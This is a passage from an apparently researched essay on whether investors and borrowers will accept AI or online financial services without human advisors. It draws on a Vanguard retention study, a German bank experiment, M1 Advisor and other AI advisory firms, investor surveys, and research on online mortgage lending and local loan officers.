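The client is more likely to quit when the value of staying, *C*, is low:

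*chance of quitting this month = 1 / (1 + e^(C/η))*

The term *η* represents everything else that makes people leave, such as a sudden need for cash. A client who is certain of *m* and expects to keep investing for 15 years (180 months) has *C* = 180 × (*m* + *u*).

Greig and colleagues set *m* at 0.21 percent a month, the average difference between the returns of advised and self-directed clients. They chose the remaining values to match the rates at which clients actually quit during their first 15 months, with each type of advisor and after good and bad returns. In the best fit, *u* was 0.396 percent a month for clients of low-retention advisors and 0.421 percent for the others. With *η* at 0.201, the formula gives monthly quit rates of about 0.44 and 0.35 percent, respectively, close to the actual rates.

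The difference in *u* is 0.30 percent, or 30 basis points, a year. This equals Vanguard's whole fee, so the service might feel free to a client with a high-retention advisor. These clients were also more confident in their estimates. They behaved as if they had already seen about 20 years of performance data when they joined, compared with about 12 years for the others. If the service fell 2 percentage points short of expectations in a month, the more confident client would lower their estimate by 0.008 points and the less confident one by 0.014.

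Greig and colleagues estimate that moving from a low-retention to a high-retention advisor is worth as much to a client as a one-off payment of 9.6 percent of their initial wealth, or about $73,000 for the average client. Nearly all of this comes from *u*, since raising *u* alone would be worth 8.9 percent of wealth, compared with 0.4 percent for raising the client's confidence alone.

The firm also gains, because clients who stay keep paying fees. This gain is 0.16 percent of assets in the paper's results table but 0.26 percent in its text. Even the lower figure is about $1,200 for the average client, probably enough to pay for an extra 18 minutes of meetings a year. Vanguard therefore had a commercial reason to employ good advisors even if they did not improve clients' returns.

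### How solid the estimates are

The 9.6 percent figure is much less certain than the 30 basis points. In the model, even a client with a low-retention advisor gets an ongoing benefit of almost 4.8 percent a year on top of any extra return, which is surprisingly large for a service that cost 0.30 percent. Greig and colleagues suggest that the benefit may include services such as tax planning, or that clients expected better returns than the record justified. Inertia seems at least as likely an explanation. The model has no separate term for the effort of moving an account, so a client who stays out of habit looks the same as one who benefits from the service.

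Inertia should affect both groups about equally, so it leaves the difference between them largely intact, but it inflates the 9.6 percent. The model's numbers imply that clients stay an average of about 100 months with a low-retention advisor and 111 months with a high-retention one. Around 70 percent of the estimated gain comes from those extra months, each counted in the model at the full ongoing benefit. If the 4.8 percent were all inertia, the better advisor would be worth closer to 5 percent of wealth.

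The split between confidence and ongoing benefit is also uncertain. Greig and colleagues assume that all clients start with the same, correct estimate of the extra return. If a persuasive advisor made clients too optimistic about returns, the model would count that optimism as part of *u*. The exit interviews suggest that beliefs matter more than the model allows, since disagreeing with the investment approach is a belief about the service. Comparing clients by tenure should help settle this. If advisors work by teaching clients about the service, they should matter less once clients have seen years of results. The paper's introduction reports this pattern, but in its regression the advisor's effect after a bad month is larger among long-standing clients, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

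The *u* in the choice rule therefore has several causes. It includes some preference for a person, some useful work on tax and debt that counts as a quality gap, and probably some distrust of the software, which a good advisor eases.

A bigger limitation is that every client in the study had a human advisor. The 30 basis points measure the advantage of a better advisor over a worse one, and the value of having any advisor could be much higher or lower. If one introductory call provides most of the reassurance, even a mediocre advisor is worth a lot. But many clients might have stayed just as long with no one to call. The paper also notes that good advisors may have the same effect when people choose the portfolios, so the result isn't necessarily specific to algorithms.

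The clients were also unusual. They were 64 years old on average, well off, and had all signed up for a service that required a conversation with a person. Younger investors with small balances might care less about having a human advisor. The period included no crash on the scale of 2008, which would have been a tougher test of an advisor's ability to keep clients calm. Greig worked at Vanguard, as Utkus had until 2020, and the firm has an interest in the conclusion that its advisors are valuable. But outsiders would have struggled to get such detailed records, and the finding that half of the advisors were noticeably worse at keeping clients doesn't flatter the firm.

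Software might be able to copy the useful part of what high-retention advisors did, which was to contact clients regularly before anything went wrong. But investors ignored the French alerts more in falling markets, so automating that contact may not be simple. However, it is harder to persuade someone to buy shares during a slump than to respond to a routine check-in, and neither study compared the same message from a person and from a program.

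### Advice with a banker behind it

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) varied whether a person was involved. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The task was to judge whether a loan was worth the risk of default, based on seven facts such as the borrower's income and the interest rate.

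The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73 percent accuracy. In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisors each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating. They had the final say and earned money for being right. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70 percent of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate. That difference could be due to chance, so the advisors didn't clearly improve or worsen the advice.

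That autumn, research assistants approached customers in two branches and offered them ten real loans from the past, with €100 to invest or keep in each case. Customers decided once without advice and again with it. At least a tenth of them would receive the outcome of one of their decisions in cash. The analysis covers 130 people in three groups:

- 45 received the AI's advice and knew where it came from.
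- 42 received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and knew that both were involved.
- 43 received the same advice as the second group but were told only about the banker.

On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 68 percent of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79 percent when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the rate of following advice by 15.5 percentage points. It also raised customers' payoffs, because the advice was right on seven of the ten loans. If the advice had been bad, the same willingness to follow it would have cost them money.

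Customers who didn't know about the AI followed the advice at least as often as those who did. This is evidence against the explanation that customers expected a banker and an AI together to be more accurate than either one alone. Yang and colleagues also found that the banker's effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, and suggest that people rely on a human presence when they feel unsure. With so few customers, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

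They investigated the reasons further in a 2024 online experiment with 100 German speakers, who all received identical advice with the same stated accuracy of about 70 percent. Participants answered questions about, among other things, their confidence in the advisor's competence, their emotional trust in the advisor (roughly, how comfortable they felt relying on the advisor), and who was responsible for the decision. Emotional trust best explained why participants followed the banker more. Shared responsibility did not emerge as the main reason, which counts against liability as the explanation here. Confidence in the advisor's competence was not the best explanation either, but that result is less reliable because answers to the questions meant to measure it were not very consistent with one another, and the researchers had to drop one question.

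Under the choice rule, this looks more like a preference than a mistaken belief about the software's accuracy. The effect appeared even though the customers never spoke to the banker and only read that one had been involved. A bank could get the same result by having an employee sign off on automated advice, at a fraction of the cost of a meeting. The transaction would still count as human-mediated, but the employee would do very little of the work. However, these customers still visited a bank branch in 2021, so they may have liked bankers more than most people do.

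Other experiments have found no such preference. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants trusted a robo-advisor called FinBot about as much as a human advisor and invested similarly with both, although they rated the human as slightly more dependable. The paper notes that people might still favour a human when their own money is at stake. The German bank's customers were also investing money they had just been given, and neither experiment charged participants extra for a human advisor.

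## AI investment advisors that employ no human advisors

The German bank's customers were more willing to follow advice when a banker was involved. M1 Advisor, which the Chicago investing app M1 launched on 6 October 2026, uses an AI system instead of a banker to recommend what each client should buy, sell or hold. M1 does not allow its staff to change the advice. US law permits this, and M1 will charge no advisory fee until at least 2028, so neither regulation nor price can explain why an investor would turn it down.

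### How M1 Advisor works

A client opens an M1 brokerage account, signs a separate advisory agreement and answers questions about their finances, goals and risk tolerance. They can then ask the AI questions in a chat. The AI uses language models from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reads the client's holdings at M1, and recommends specific investments. Unlike Robinhood's agents, it cannot place trades or move money, so the client must carry out any recommendation themselves.

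M1's advisory arm has 14 employees, none of whom perform advisory functions, according to Cohen (2026) in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*, which cites Form ADV, the registration form that investment advisers file with the SEC. Under a July version of M1's *Investment Advisory Agreement* (2026), staff may fix technical problems and explain how the software works. They also check samples of its answers, but no one approves an answer before the client sees it. M1's *Form CRS Customer Relationship Summary* (2026), a short disclosure for retail clients, states that human advisory staff do not review accounts.

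The service covers less than a good human advisor would, and the quality gap is still large for someone with complicated finances. Its securities advice is limited to investments held at M1, which excludes most workplace retirement plans. M1 offers no estate planning, insurance or tax preparation, and clients can't tell the AI to avoid an industry they object to. M1's chief executive, Brian Barnes, told Cohen that the service could work out which shares a client should sell to cover a tax bill and how much tax each choice would incur. But in the July agreement, M1 states that it does not provide tax advice and refers clients to a tax advisor.

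On 1 October, five days before M1 Advisor launched, M1's advisory arm reported $1.48 billion across 11,400 accounts, so the total does not measure demand for the product. Some accounts may belong to people who joined a trial, since M1 described the product on a help page as in beta testing. The total also includes money clients already held at M1, whether or not they ever followed a recommendation.

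M1 Advisor accounts average about $130,000, compared with roughly $47,000 per client across M1's platform. For a $130,000 account, a human advisor charging 1 percent would cost $1,300 a year more than M1 Advisor. M1 has not decided what to charge after 2027 but promises 30 days' notice of any fee.

### The internet adviser exemption

Small investment advisers in the United States normally register with individual states, and the SEC generally registers only advisers managing about $100 million or more. An online firm with clients across the country might therefore have to register in dozens of states before it had much money to manage. The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Adopts Amendments to the Internet Adviser Exemption* explains that the SEC created an exemption in 2002 to spare such firms that burden. They can register with the SEC without meeting the asset minimum, but they have the same legal duties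 as other SEC-registered advisers.

The SEC (2024) tightened the exemption's conditions. A firm must now have a working interactive website at all times, use it to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis, and give all its advice through it. Previously, a firm could advise up to 14 clients a year by other means. The law firm Stradley (2024) notes that advisers who give "human-directed advice" can no longer use the exemption. Abuse was one reason for the change. Global Relay's *SEC's rule amendments target IAs operating through the internet* quotes then SEC chair Gary Gensler as saying that nearly half of the firms examined had claimed the exemption without qualifying for it.

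The exemption discourages firms that depend on it from using human advisors, because a firm could lose its SEC registration if an employee telephoned a nervous client and recommended not selling. M1 probably no longer depends on the exemption, because its $1.48 billion under management is far above the ordinary minimum for SEC registration. It could presumably register in the usual way and hire advisors, so its decision not to hire them is commercial.

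Registration mostly requires disclosure and internal controls. The firm describes its services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, confirms on Form ADV that its website is operating, and maintains a compliance program. The SEC does not test the advice before the firm offers it to the public. Human advisors usually have to pass an exam or hold a recognized credential, but there is no equivalent requirement for software.

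### Who answers for bad advice

M1 accepts a fiduciary duty for the AI's investment advice, whichever company's model produced it. Barnes told Cohen that clients have the same remedies as they would with any SEC-registered adviser. He said M1 would be accountable for advice that failed the client, but not for an investment that merely lost value.

The agreement excludes indirect and punitive damages, including lost profits. It leaves in place M1's fiduciary duty, clients' rights under securities law, and liability for fraud, gross negligence or a material breach. If the AI misread a cautious client's profile and recommended a high-risk fund, the client might recover the money lost, but probably not the profit a suitable portfolio would have made.

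M1 also warns that the AI may produce plausible but false information, and tells clients to verify any fact that matters to an investment decision. Clients can look up a fund's fee in a minute, but judging whether the fund suits them is much harder, and that is why most people want an advisor. Clients agree to cover M1's costs from claims caused by inaccurate or incomplete information they supplied, unless M1's own serious misconduct was the main cause.

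Disputes go to individual arbitration, and clients give up the right to join a class action. Human advisors' contracts often require arbitration too, but the waiver matters more with software advisors, which can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts. If an error cost 5,000 clients $400 each, they would lose $2 million in total, but few would go to arbitration over $400. The SEC could still act against the firm.

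Clients also have narrower rights under the 1940 law that governs investment advisers than they might expect from the term "fiduciary duty." In 1979 the Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under that law. They can cancel the contract and recover what they paid for the advice, but M1 currently charges nothing for it. To recover investment losses, they have to sue on other grounds, such as the contract or state law. The ruling applies equally to clients of human advisors, so it doesn't contradict Barnes.

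### A firm's promise and a named advisor

M1's *What is an AI financial advisor?* acknowledges a difference in accountability between human advisers and software. A registered human adviser has a professional obligation to the client and a record that anyone can look up. Software has neither, and any obligation comes from the firm behind it.

A firm's promise to compensate clients may be just as good as having a named advisor to claim against. When an employed advisor makes an expensive mistake, the client usually claims against the employer anyway, because the employer has more money. The promise is less reassuring from a startup with a handful of staff, because it is worth only what the company or its insurer can pay.

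A named advisor also risks their own licence or reputation, and a client can check that person's record before hiring them. A firm's record is harder to interpret. For example, Cohen notes that M1's affiliated brokerage paid $850,000 in 2024 over violations in its social media influencer program, which has little bearing on whether the AI gives good advice.

The experiments described earlier suggest that a strong promise from the firm could partly substitute for a human advisor. In Erlei's experiment, customers approached AI sellers as often as human ones once a rule forced sellers to solve the problem. M1 has a weaker obligation, which is to give careful advice, and a client whose portfolio has fallen can't easily tell bad advice from bad luck. In the German bank's online experiment, shared responsibility was not the main reason people preferred advice with a banker behind it. A strong promise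 might therefore satisfy clients who want recourse but do little for those who find a person reassuring.

M1 also concedes part of this, observing that talking a client out of selling in a downturn is not mainly a matter of information. M1 Advisor is two months old, so it is too early for retention figures to settle the question. The most useful figures will come from a falling market. The clients Greig and colleagues studied were more likely to quit in falling markets, even though they all had a human advisor.

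### Astor, Era and Range

Astor, a startup that connects to a customer's existing brokerage account, gives AI investment advice by text or voice. *A startup called Astor plugs into your brokerage account* (Roberts, 2026) reports that it had about 4,000 customers in April and charged $15 a month, or $40 for unlimited use. FinTech Global's *Astor raises $5m seed to democratise investment advice* reports that users had linked accounts worth more than $200 million, though Astor does not manage that money. That is about $50,000 per customer, so the $15 plan costs 0.36 percent of the average customer's linked assets a year, slightly more than a typical robo-advisor charges. One of the founders, Bruno Koba, has passed the Series 65, an exam for people who give investment advice, but he leaves fact-checking Astor's advice to other AI agents.

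InvestmentNews' *No advisors, no problem?* reported in March 2026 that Era had registered with the SEC and had no client-facing advisors. Era had five full-time employees and more than 15,000 users of an existing app, but its investment product was still in beta and it managed no client money. Clients choose from preset portfolios, so the service resembles an older robo-advisor with AI agents added. The agents can move money between accounts within limits the client sets.

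Range is a better test of whether people will give up an advisor they already have. Its chief executive, Fahad Hassan, said in March that it planned to eliminate its advisors within one to three years, though it might keep some for very wealthy clients who insist on a person. InvestmentNews' *RIA startup Range plans to eliminate its advisor workforce* (2026) reported that the firm had about 25 advisors, more than 6,000 clients and $700 million in assets. Hassan said Range had hired advisors to learn how they worked so it could automate the job. The firm was then advertising for seven more. NerdWallet's *Range Review 2026* (2026) still describes a human team, with fees of $3,950 to $12,500 a year.

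If Range removed the advisors and kept its prices, the number of clients who left would be some of the best available evidence on the human premium. Ben Henry-Moreland and Michael Kitces expect trouble. In InvestmentNews' *Range reiterates plan to eliminate human advisors in favor of AI* (2026), they argue that clients who pay thousands of dollars a year expect a person, and that software would have to be much cheaper. They add that losing clients faster would make the problem worse. If a firm keeps a share *r* of its clients each year, a client stays on average

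*1 / (1 − r)* years

At 95 percent annual retention, the low end of what they consider usual for human advisors, a client stays 20 years on average. At 80 percent, the average is five years, so each client brings in a quarter of the revenue even if the fee doesn't change. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, however, and both men work in the advice industry. According to Financial Planning's *Don't think AI will replace you?*, Mark Stancato, who was a lead advisor at Range for two years, also disagrees with Hassan, but he now runs his own advisory firm.

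Other firms are using AI to have fewer advisors serve more clients. Cohen (2026), in *Adam Dell's Domain Money lays off advisors, citing AI and efficiency*, reports that Domain Money cut its advisor team after improvements in AI allowed each advisor to serve up to 150 clients. The advice is still human-mediated, so falling employment among advisors wouldn't prove that clients had accepted advice without a human advisor.

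### What investors say they want

In June 2026 Vanguard surveyed 6,686 of its investors, about a third of whom had used AI for help with their finances. Almazora reports that 32 percent of these AI users said it had made them value human advice more, and 2.9 percent said less. AI had apparently made no difference for the other 65 percent or so. Even among younger investors, only 4 percent let AI make decisions for them.

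Between 80 and 85 percent of respondents in each age group were uncomfortable with AI acting on their behalf. M1 Advisor avoids that objection because it can't act for its users. Respondents may also have been reacting to the word "AI", since clients of Vanguard's own hybrid service have let an algorithm trade for them for years.

Among investors younger than the baby boomers, 63 percent had little or no trust in financial guidance from conversational AI. Some of that distrust may be justified. Of investors who had used AI, 37 percent said it had given them wrong or misleading information, and another 44 percent couldn't tell whether it had, as one would expect with a credence good. If investors rarely check a human advisor's work, they are less likely to catch its mistakes, so human advisors may seem more reliable by comparison than they are.

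About four in ten AI users thought chatbots were better than human advisors at avoiding conflicts of interest. That is reasonable if the chatbot's owner sells no investments. But M1's clients must use its affiliated brokerage, which earns money from their trades, uninvested cash and borrowing. M1 discloses this and says its policies still require recommendations to serve the client. If brokerages end up supplying most AI advice, investors may lose the impartiality that attracted some of them to chatbots.

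*Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* (Randall, 2026) describes a survey of 2,123 US investors with at least $100,000 to invest, which the accounting firm KPMG conducted for SIFMA, a securities industry association. Among Gen Z, the youngest adults, 10 percent trusted AI alone as their main source of investment advice, down from 20 percent a year earlier. Few people that young have $100,000 to invest, so the group may have been small. If each year's survey included 100 of them, the drop would be only borderline statistically significant. Among all investors surveyed, 43 percent were unlikely to change providers for better digital and AI features, up from 35 percent, though that could reflect inertia as much as loyalty to a human advisor.

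Vanguard sells human advice and SIFMA represents firms that do, so both benefit from results like these, but their choice of respondents may matter more. Vanguard asked its own customers, and the KPMG survey excluded people with less than $100,000, many of whom have no human advisor to compare with the software. Barnes says a wealth manager can't profitably serve a family with $100,000, and Era's founders say they want the clients that human advisors can't reach. For those people the alternative to AI advice is often no advice, so firms like M1 could sign up many of them without taking clients from human advisors.

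## Online mortgages in the United States

A mortgage is a far bigger commitment than trying an AI advisor, but parts of it are easier to judge. Two lenders offering the same 30-year loan differ mainly in the interest rate and fees, which US lenders must disclose on a standard form. By 2017 some borrowers could get a loan approved and lock in the rate without speaking to anyone. Many still deal with a loan officer, who works for the lender, or a mortgage broker, who arranges loans from several lenders.

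### From application to closing

*The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending* (Fuster, Plosser and colleagues, 2018) describes how a home buyer gets a loan. The buyer first applies for a pre-approval, a nonbinding letter indicating how much the lender would offer, which sellers often want to see. After the buyer and seller agree on a price, the lender underwrites the loan, which means checking documents on income, savings and debts and deciding whether to lend. The lender usually orders an appraisal, an independent estimate of the house's value. At closing, the borrower signs and the money and the deed change hands.

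| Step | What software can do | Where a person usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Application and pre-approval | Take the whole application online, at two US lenders in 2010 and 18 by 2017 | Answering questions, comparing loans |
| Document checks | Pull bank and tax records directly, read uploaded papers | Sorting out missing or conflicting papers |
| Underwriting | Recommend a decision, since the 1990s | Reviewing the file, judging unusual cases |
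| Appraisal | Estimate the value from past sales, for some loans | Inspecting the house |
| Closing | Record signatures electronically | Notary or settlement agent |

Automation began in the middle of this process in the 1990s, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, introduced software that checks applications against their rules. *Fintech Lending and Mortgage Credit Access* (Jagtiani, Lambie-Hanson and Lambie-Hanson, 2019) cites evidence that the software raised homeownership, especially among people whom lenders had previously rejected because their debts were high relative to their income. Fannie Mae added machine learning to its version, Desktop Underwriter, in January 2026, according to WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026).

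For years, loan officers supplied the facts that underwriting software needs. Online lenders automated much of this work in the 2010s. Their systems collected account statements and tax returns electronically, flagged missing documents and checked whether a borrower's bank deposits matched their payslips.

Appraisal and closing, the last two steps, have been slower to change. In 2018 Fuster and colleagues wrote that local appraisers still did every appraisal for a home purchase, though Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now waive the requirement for some loans. At closing, a lender can use an eNote, an electronic version of the borrower's promise to repay. Ahmed and Finkelstein (2026), in *eNotes Hit 15% of MERS Volume; Laggards Risk $300/Loan*, report that nine in ten lenders in a survey of 100 used some form of digital mortgage, but eNotes made up only 15 percent of volume at MERS, the industry's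 registry. An eNote works only if the lender, the settlement agent and whoever later buys the loan can all handle it, so borrowers' feelings about dealing with people probably explain little of that gap.

### Faster loans at similar prices

Fuster and colleagues started applications at 135 large lenders that don't take deposits, and counted a lender as online if the applicant could reach a pre-approval decision based on a full credit check on its website. Most of the websites stopped before that point and told the applicant to contact a loan officer or broker. Lending by the online lenders grew from $34 billion in 2010, or 2 percent of the market, to $161 billion in 2016, or 8 percent. The largest was Quicken Loans, now called Rocket Mortgage, which in 2015 introduced an online application that could produce a decision in as little as eight minutes.

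The researchers then compared how long lenders took to process millions of applications, using a regression of the form

*days = β × online + local conditions that month + borrower and loan details*

where *online* is 1 for an online lender and 0 for any other. The coefficient *β* is therefore the difference in days between similar applications from the same neighbourhood in the same month. It was −9.2 days for purchases and −14.6 days for refinances, in which owners replace their existing mortgage with a new one. The average loan took a little over 50 days, so online lenders were about 20 percent faster overall. They also coped better with busy periods. When applications doubled across the country, processing slowed by 7.5 days at online lenders and 13.5 days at others.

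Jagtiani and colleagues point out that online lenders may have attracted organized borrowers, who would have been quick with any lender. Fuster and colleagues could not rule this out, but the gap in speed tended to widen when they controlled for more details about the borrower and loan, and online lenders gained most in places where other lenders had been slow. The speed didn't come from carelessness either. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves many buyers with small down payments and weak credit, defaults were about 25 percent lower at online lenders after adjusting for credit scores.

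Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, put online lenders' share higher, at about 12 percent in 2015, using a slightly different list of lenders and sample. Compared with customers of other non-bank lenders, online borrowers had slightly higher incomes, were much less likely to have FHA loans and were more often refinancing. On ordinary loans, online lenders charged 13 basis points more than banks did to similar borrowers in the same zip code and quarter, and 14 to 16 more than other non-bank lenders. On a $300,000 loan, 13 basis points is about $390 a year.

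Buchak and colleagues suggest that online borrowers paid more for convenience, which would make the human premium negative for this group. They also allow that these borrowers may have been less sensitive to price, or that the lenders were better at identifying who would pay more. Early repayment could also explain the higher rates. Online borrowers were about 7 percentage points more likely to pay off the loan within two years, compared with a typical rate of 11 percent, and investors who buy mortgages may want a higher rate to make up for interest they expect to lose. According to Jagtiani and colleagues, the online premium disappears when Quicken is left out, so it may reflect that company's marketing more than online borrowing itself.

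Fuster and colleagues found no significant difference in interest rates on FHA loans between online and other lenders. So a borrower who gave up a loan officer in these years saved time but little or no interest, whereas the investor in the earlier example could save $1,500 a year by giving up a human advisor. Under the choice rule, even a mild preference for a person was enough to keep a borrower with a loan officer.

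### Online lenders with people on the phone

Both studies classified lenders rather than individual loans, so their figures of 8 and 12 percent don't measure how many borrowers did without a loan officer. A Quicken customer who started on the website and then phoned four times counted as an online borrower. Fuster and colleagues note that online lenders offered phone and email support and still employed human underwriters. Buchak and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a lender as online only if nearly all of the application took place without human involvement from the lender. They describe how a Quicken borrower could get an approval and lock a rate alone and first meet a loan officer at closing, but the data don't record how many borrowers did so. Jagtiani and colleagues, who estimate that online lenders made about one in ten mortgages by 2017, counted all of Quicken's loans, including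 those from its other sales channels.

In a 2017 survey by Ellie Mae, a mortgage software company, 11 percent of homeowners had completed their latest mortgage entirely online, 57 percent had done it in person and 28 percent had combined the two (RISMedia, 2017). By 2021, many more applications arrived through websites. National Mortgage News' *Most borrowers prefer hybrid user experience, not just tech* reports a survey that year in which 91 percent of lenders offered online options, and 60 percent of those lenders received more than half of their applications that way. Yet only 11 percent of the 2,000 borrowers and renters surveyed wanted a purely digital experience, while 24 percent wanted a purely traditional one and 65 percent wanted a mixture.

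An online application can also involve a lot of human help. In a survey reported by Dodd Frank Update, 58 percent of respondents said their loan officer had filled out the application for them. In another survey, reported in National Mortgage Professional's *Buyers Express Praise and Concern for Online Applications*, about a quarter of those who used an online application started it on the website but didn't finish it there. Lenders can easily count applications that arrive through a website, but they rarely publish the figure a forecaster would want, which is how many borrowers reach closing without talking to anyone.

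Attitudes appear to have changed by 2026. In Veterans United's *Homebuyers Now Trust AI at Every Step of Their Biggest Financial Decision* (2026), a lender's report of its own survey, 53 percent of prospective buyers said they would be comfortable buying a home with no direct human involvement. Only 25 percent would be very comfortable, according to National Mortgage Professional's *More Than Half Of Buyers Say They'd Purchase A Home Without Human*. The rise from 11 to 53 percent overstates the change because the 2021 survey asked what people preferred, and someone who would be comfortable without a loan officer may still prefer to have one. Veterans United also serves mostly military families, and a lender investing in AI has an interest in showing that customers want it.

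The same survey found less distrust than Vanguard found among its investors. National Mortgage News' *9 in 10 buyers OK sharing financial data with AI, survey finds* reports that 68 percent trusted mortgage information from AI, and 89 percent would give a lender's AI tool their financial details to get advice. Borrowers can compare a quoted rate with other lenders' offers the same day, so they may trust AI more readily with a mortgage than with a pension.

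Brokers arrange roughly a fifth of mortgages in the United States, compared with most mortgages in Britain and Australia. Most American borrowers deal directly with a lender, usually through its loan officer, so a decline in brokers' share would not show that borrowers were getting mortgages without human help.

### AI agents at Rocket and Better

Rocket introduced an AI agent for borrowers in 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Rocket Launches All-In-One Platform Rocket.com For Buyers and Owners*, it answers questions, helps fill out applications and connects users to Rocket's loan officers. Sierra, which supplies the technology, says the agent can also run a credit check, present personalized rates and adjust loan options. Borrowers can therefore use text or voice to do much of what a first meeting with a loan officer used to involve.

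In February 2026 Rocket began using AI to issue pre-approval letters to home buyers, according to Zacks' *Rocket Companies' Business Model Explained*. Borrowers completed 40 percent of these outside business hours, which suggests that the service appeals partly because it doesn't require staff to be available. Zacks reports that AI agents account for 10 percent of all Rocket's pre-approvals. That is fast growth for a new product, but pre-approval is only the first step in getting a mortgage, and the buyer may well talk to a loan officer later.

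Sierra says that clients who start with the assistant close loans at three times the rate of those who don't. Conversion is four times higher when clients use the assistant and also connect with a banker, but conversion here means applying or getting a pre-approval letter, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the banker's contribution. Both comparisons also suffer from selection bias. People who chat about interest rates for ten minutes are probably more serious about borrowing than those who glance at the home page, and those who then ask for a banker are probably more serious still.

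Much of Rocket's other AI helps its staff sell. Rocket Companies (2025) described an AI agent that picks the most promising leads for loan officers, who also use AI to write text messages to clients. Zacks reports that AI cut the time loan officers spent finding prospects from as much as two hours a day to none. These loans are still human-mediated, and each officer has more time for clients.

Better, a smaller online lender, has made the boldest claims about cost. Its chief executive at the time, Vishal Garg, told Fortune (2026) that the company's AI assistant, Betsy, had cut the cost of processing a loan to $3,000, compared with an industry average of almost $12,000. In March 2026 Better released an app within ChatGPT that can underwrite a loan in a median of 2 minutes and 24 seconds. The industry average of 21 days that Better gives for comparison consists mostly of queuing and waiting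 for documents, whereas the app works on documents that someone has already gathered. Better designed the app for loan officers, including those at rival lenders.

Although Garg's figures imply that Better should be able to undercut its competitors easily, it made another eight-figure loss in the second quarter of 2026 and will miss its target of breaking even later in the year (Martinez, 2026, *Better's new CEO pledges enterprise focus after another loss*). Advertising and overheads may have absorbed the savings, since processing loans cheaply doesn't help a lender that struggles to attract borrowers. The new chief executive, Daniel Lewis, wants to focus on business customers. Rocket, by contrast, gained share in both purchases and refinances that quarter and became the largest US mortgage lender again (Finkelstein, 2026, *Rocket Cos. records most profitable quarter in four years*).

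### What a licence requires

After the mortgage crisis, Congress passed the SAFE Act of 2008, which requires every residential mortgage loan officer to be licensed or registered. Applicants for a state licence must complete at least 20 hours of training, pass an exam and clear criminal and credit checks. Loan officers at banks only have to register. The law covers individuals who are paid to take applications or to offer or negotiate terms.

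The licensing law doesn't require borrowers to use a loan officer, and Quicken's customers were getting approvals without human contact while it was in force. Federal rules do require lenders to name the loan officer mainly responsible on the loan documents, so the paperwork may list the name and licence number of someone the borrower never spoke to. It is less clear how the rules would apply to an AI agent that negotiated terms on its own. Licensing generally makes human help more expensive, though, because loan officers at non-bank lenders have to pass an exam, which a website does not, and need a licence in every state where they serve borrowers.

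Other rules slow automation less directly. Jagtiani and colleagues explain that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the FHA prescribe detailed underwriting standards, which leaves lenders little reason to invent their own. Lenders must also give specific reasons for refusing credit, which is harder with a complicated model. WTOP found banks more cautious than online lenders about using AI. But regulation has also helped online lenders. Buchak and colleagues attribute roughly 70 percent of the growth of non-bank lenders between 2008 and 2015 to heavier rules on banks, such as capital requirements, and 30 percent to online technology.

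### Buying a home and refinancing one

Online lenders did much better in refinancing than in purchase mortgages, although the same licensing law applies to both and many people take out both at some point. This suggests that distrust of software or a liking for loan officers was not the main obstacle, since either should have held online lenders back about equally in both markets.

A refinance needs less coordination than a purchase. The owner already lives in the house, and Buchak and colleagues note that the title check, structural inspection and negotiations with a seller took place when the owner bought it. If the paperwork takes another week, the owner usually keeps making the old payment. A buyer who misses the closing date could lose the house or the deposit, and might reasonably want a person to call when a document goes missing. In the choice rule, this preference for a person is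 partly a quality gap and partly a wish for someone answerable, and neither study separates the two.

Two other findings from Fuster and colleagues suggest that discomfort with technology is not what keeps borrowers from getting mortgages online. Online lenders were more popular among older borrowers, who may have needed less guidance because they had been through the process before. Online mortgages also did not become more common in Kansas City after Google brought very fast internet service there, which served as a natural experiment in access.

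### What a local loan officer knows

*Credit Without Proximity* (Jiang, Lee and Maingi, 2026) provides the best evidence that a person can improve the outcome. It links US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 to the loan officers who handled them, and compares local officers, who worked in the applicant's county, with remote ones.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications*, a summary of the research, reports raw rejection rates for purchase applications of 3.6 percent by local officers and 5.6 percent by remote officers. For refinances, the rates were 11.5 and 16.5 percent. In close comparisons, local officers' extra approvals did not lead to more defaults, and local handling of purchase loans was associated with fewer.

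Loan officers can make this difference because they assemble the evidence that underwriters use. A local officer can call an employer or an appraiser, and may know that a large company in town hires long-term staff as contractors, whose income looks risky on a form but is steady. Jiang and colleagues found that credit scores, debts and other standard data explained less of the decisions when the officer was local, which is consistent with local officers adding their own information. The advantage was largest for applicants who looked risky on paper.

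How large it is depends on the comparison.

| Fall in rejections with a local officer, in percentage points | Purchases | Refinances |
|---|---|---|
| Same lender, same month | 0.64 | 2.86 |
| Same loan officer as well | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The second row compares applications that the same officer handled near home and far away, so its result can't be explained by local officers being better at the job. UCLA Anderson Review used the first row to estimate that local handling would have led to about 70,000 more purchase approvals and nearly 200,000 more refinances. Scaling these estimates to the second row lowers them to about 22,000 purchases and 46,000 refinances.

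UCLA Anderson Review also says that lenders who hire remote officers to save on wages are missing the big picture, but the choice may make financial sense for the lenders. If an extra approved purchase loan earned a lender a hypothetical $5,000, a 0.64-point rise in approvals would be worth $32 per application, and a modest wage saving could cover that. Most of the loss falls on the applicants who are turned away. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, technology that made remote officers more productive lowered borrowers' payments by no more than about $25 a month in most cases, while the number of creditworthy applicants who were rejected rose.

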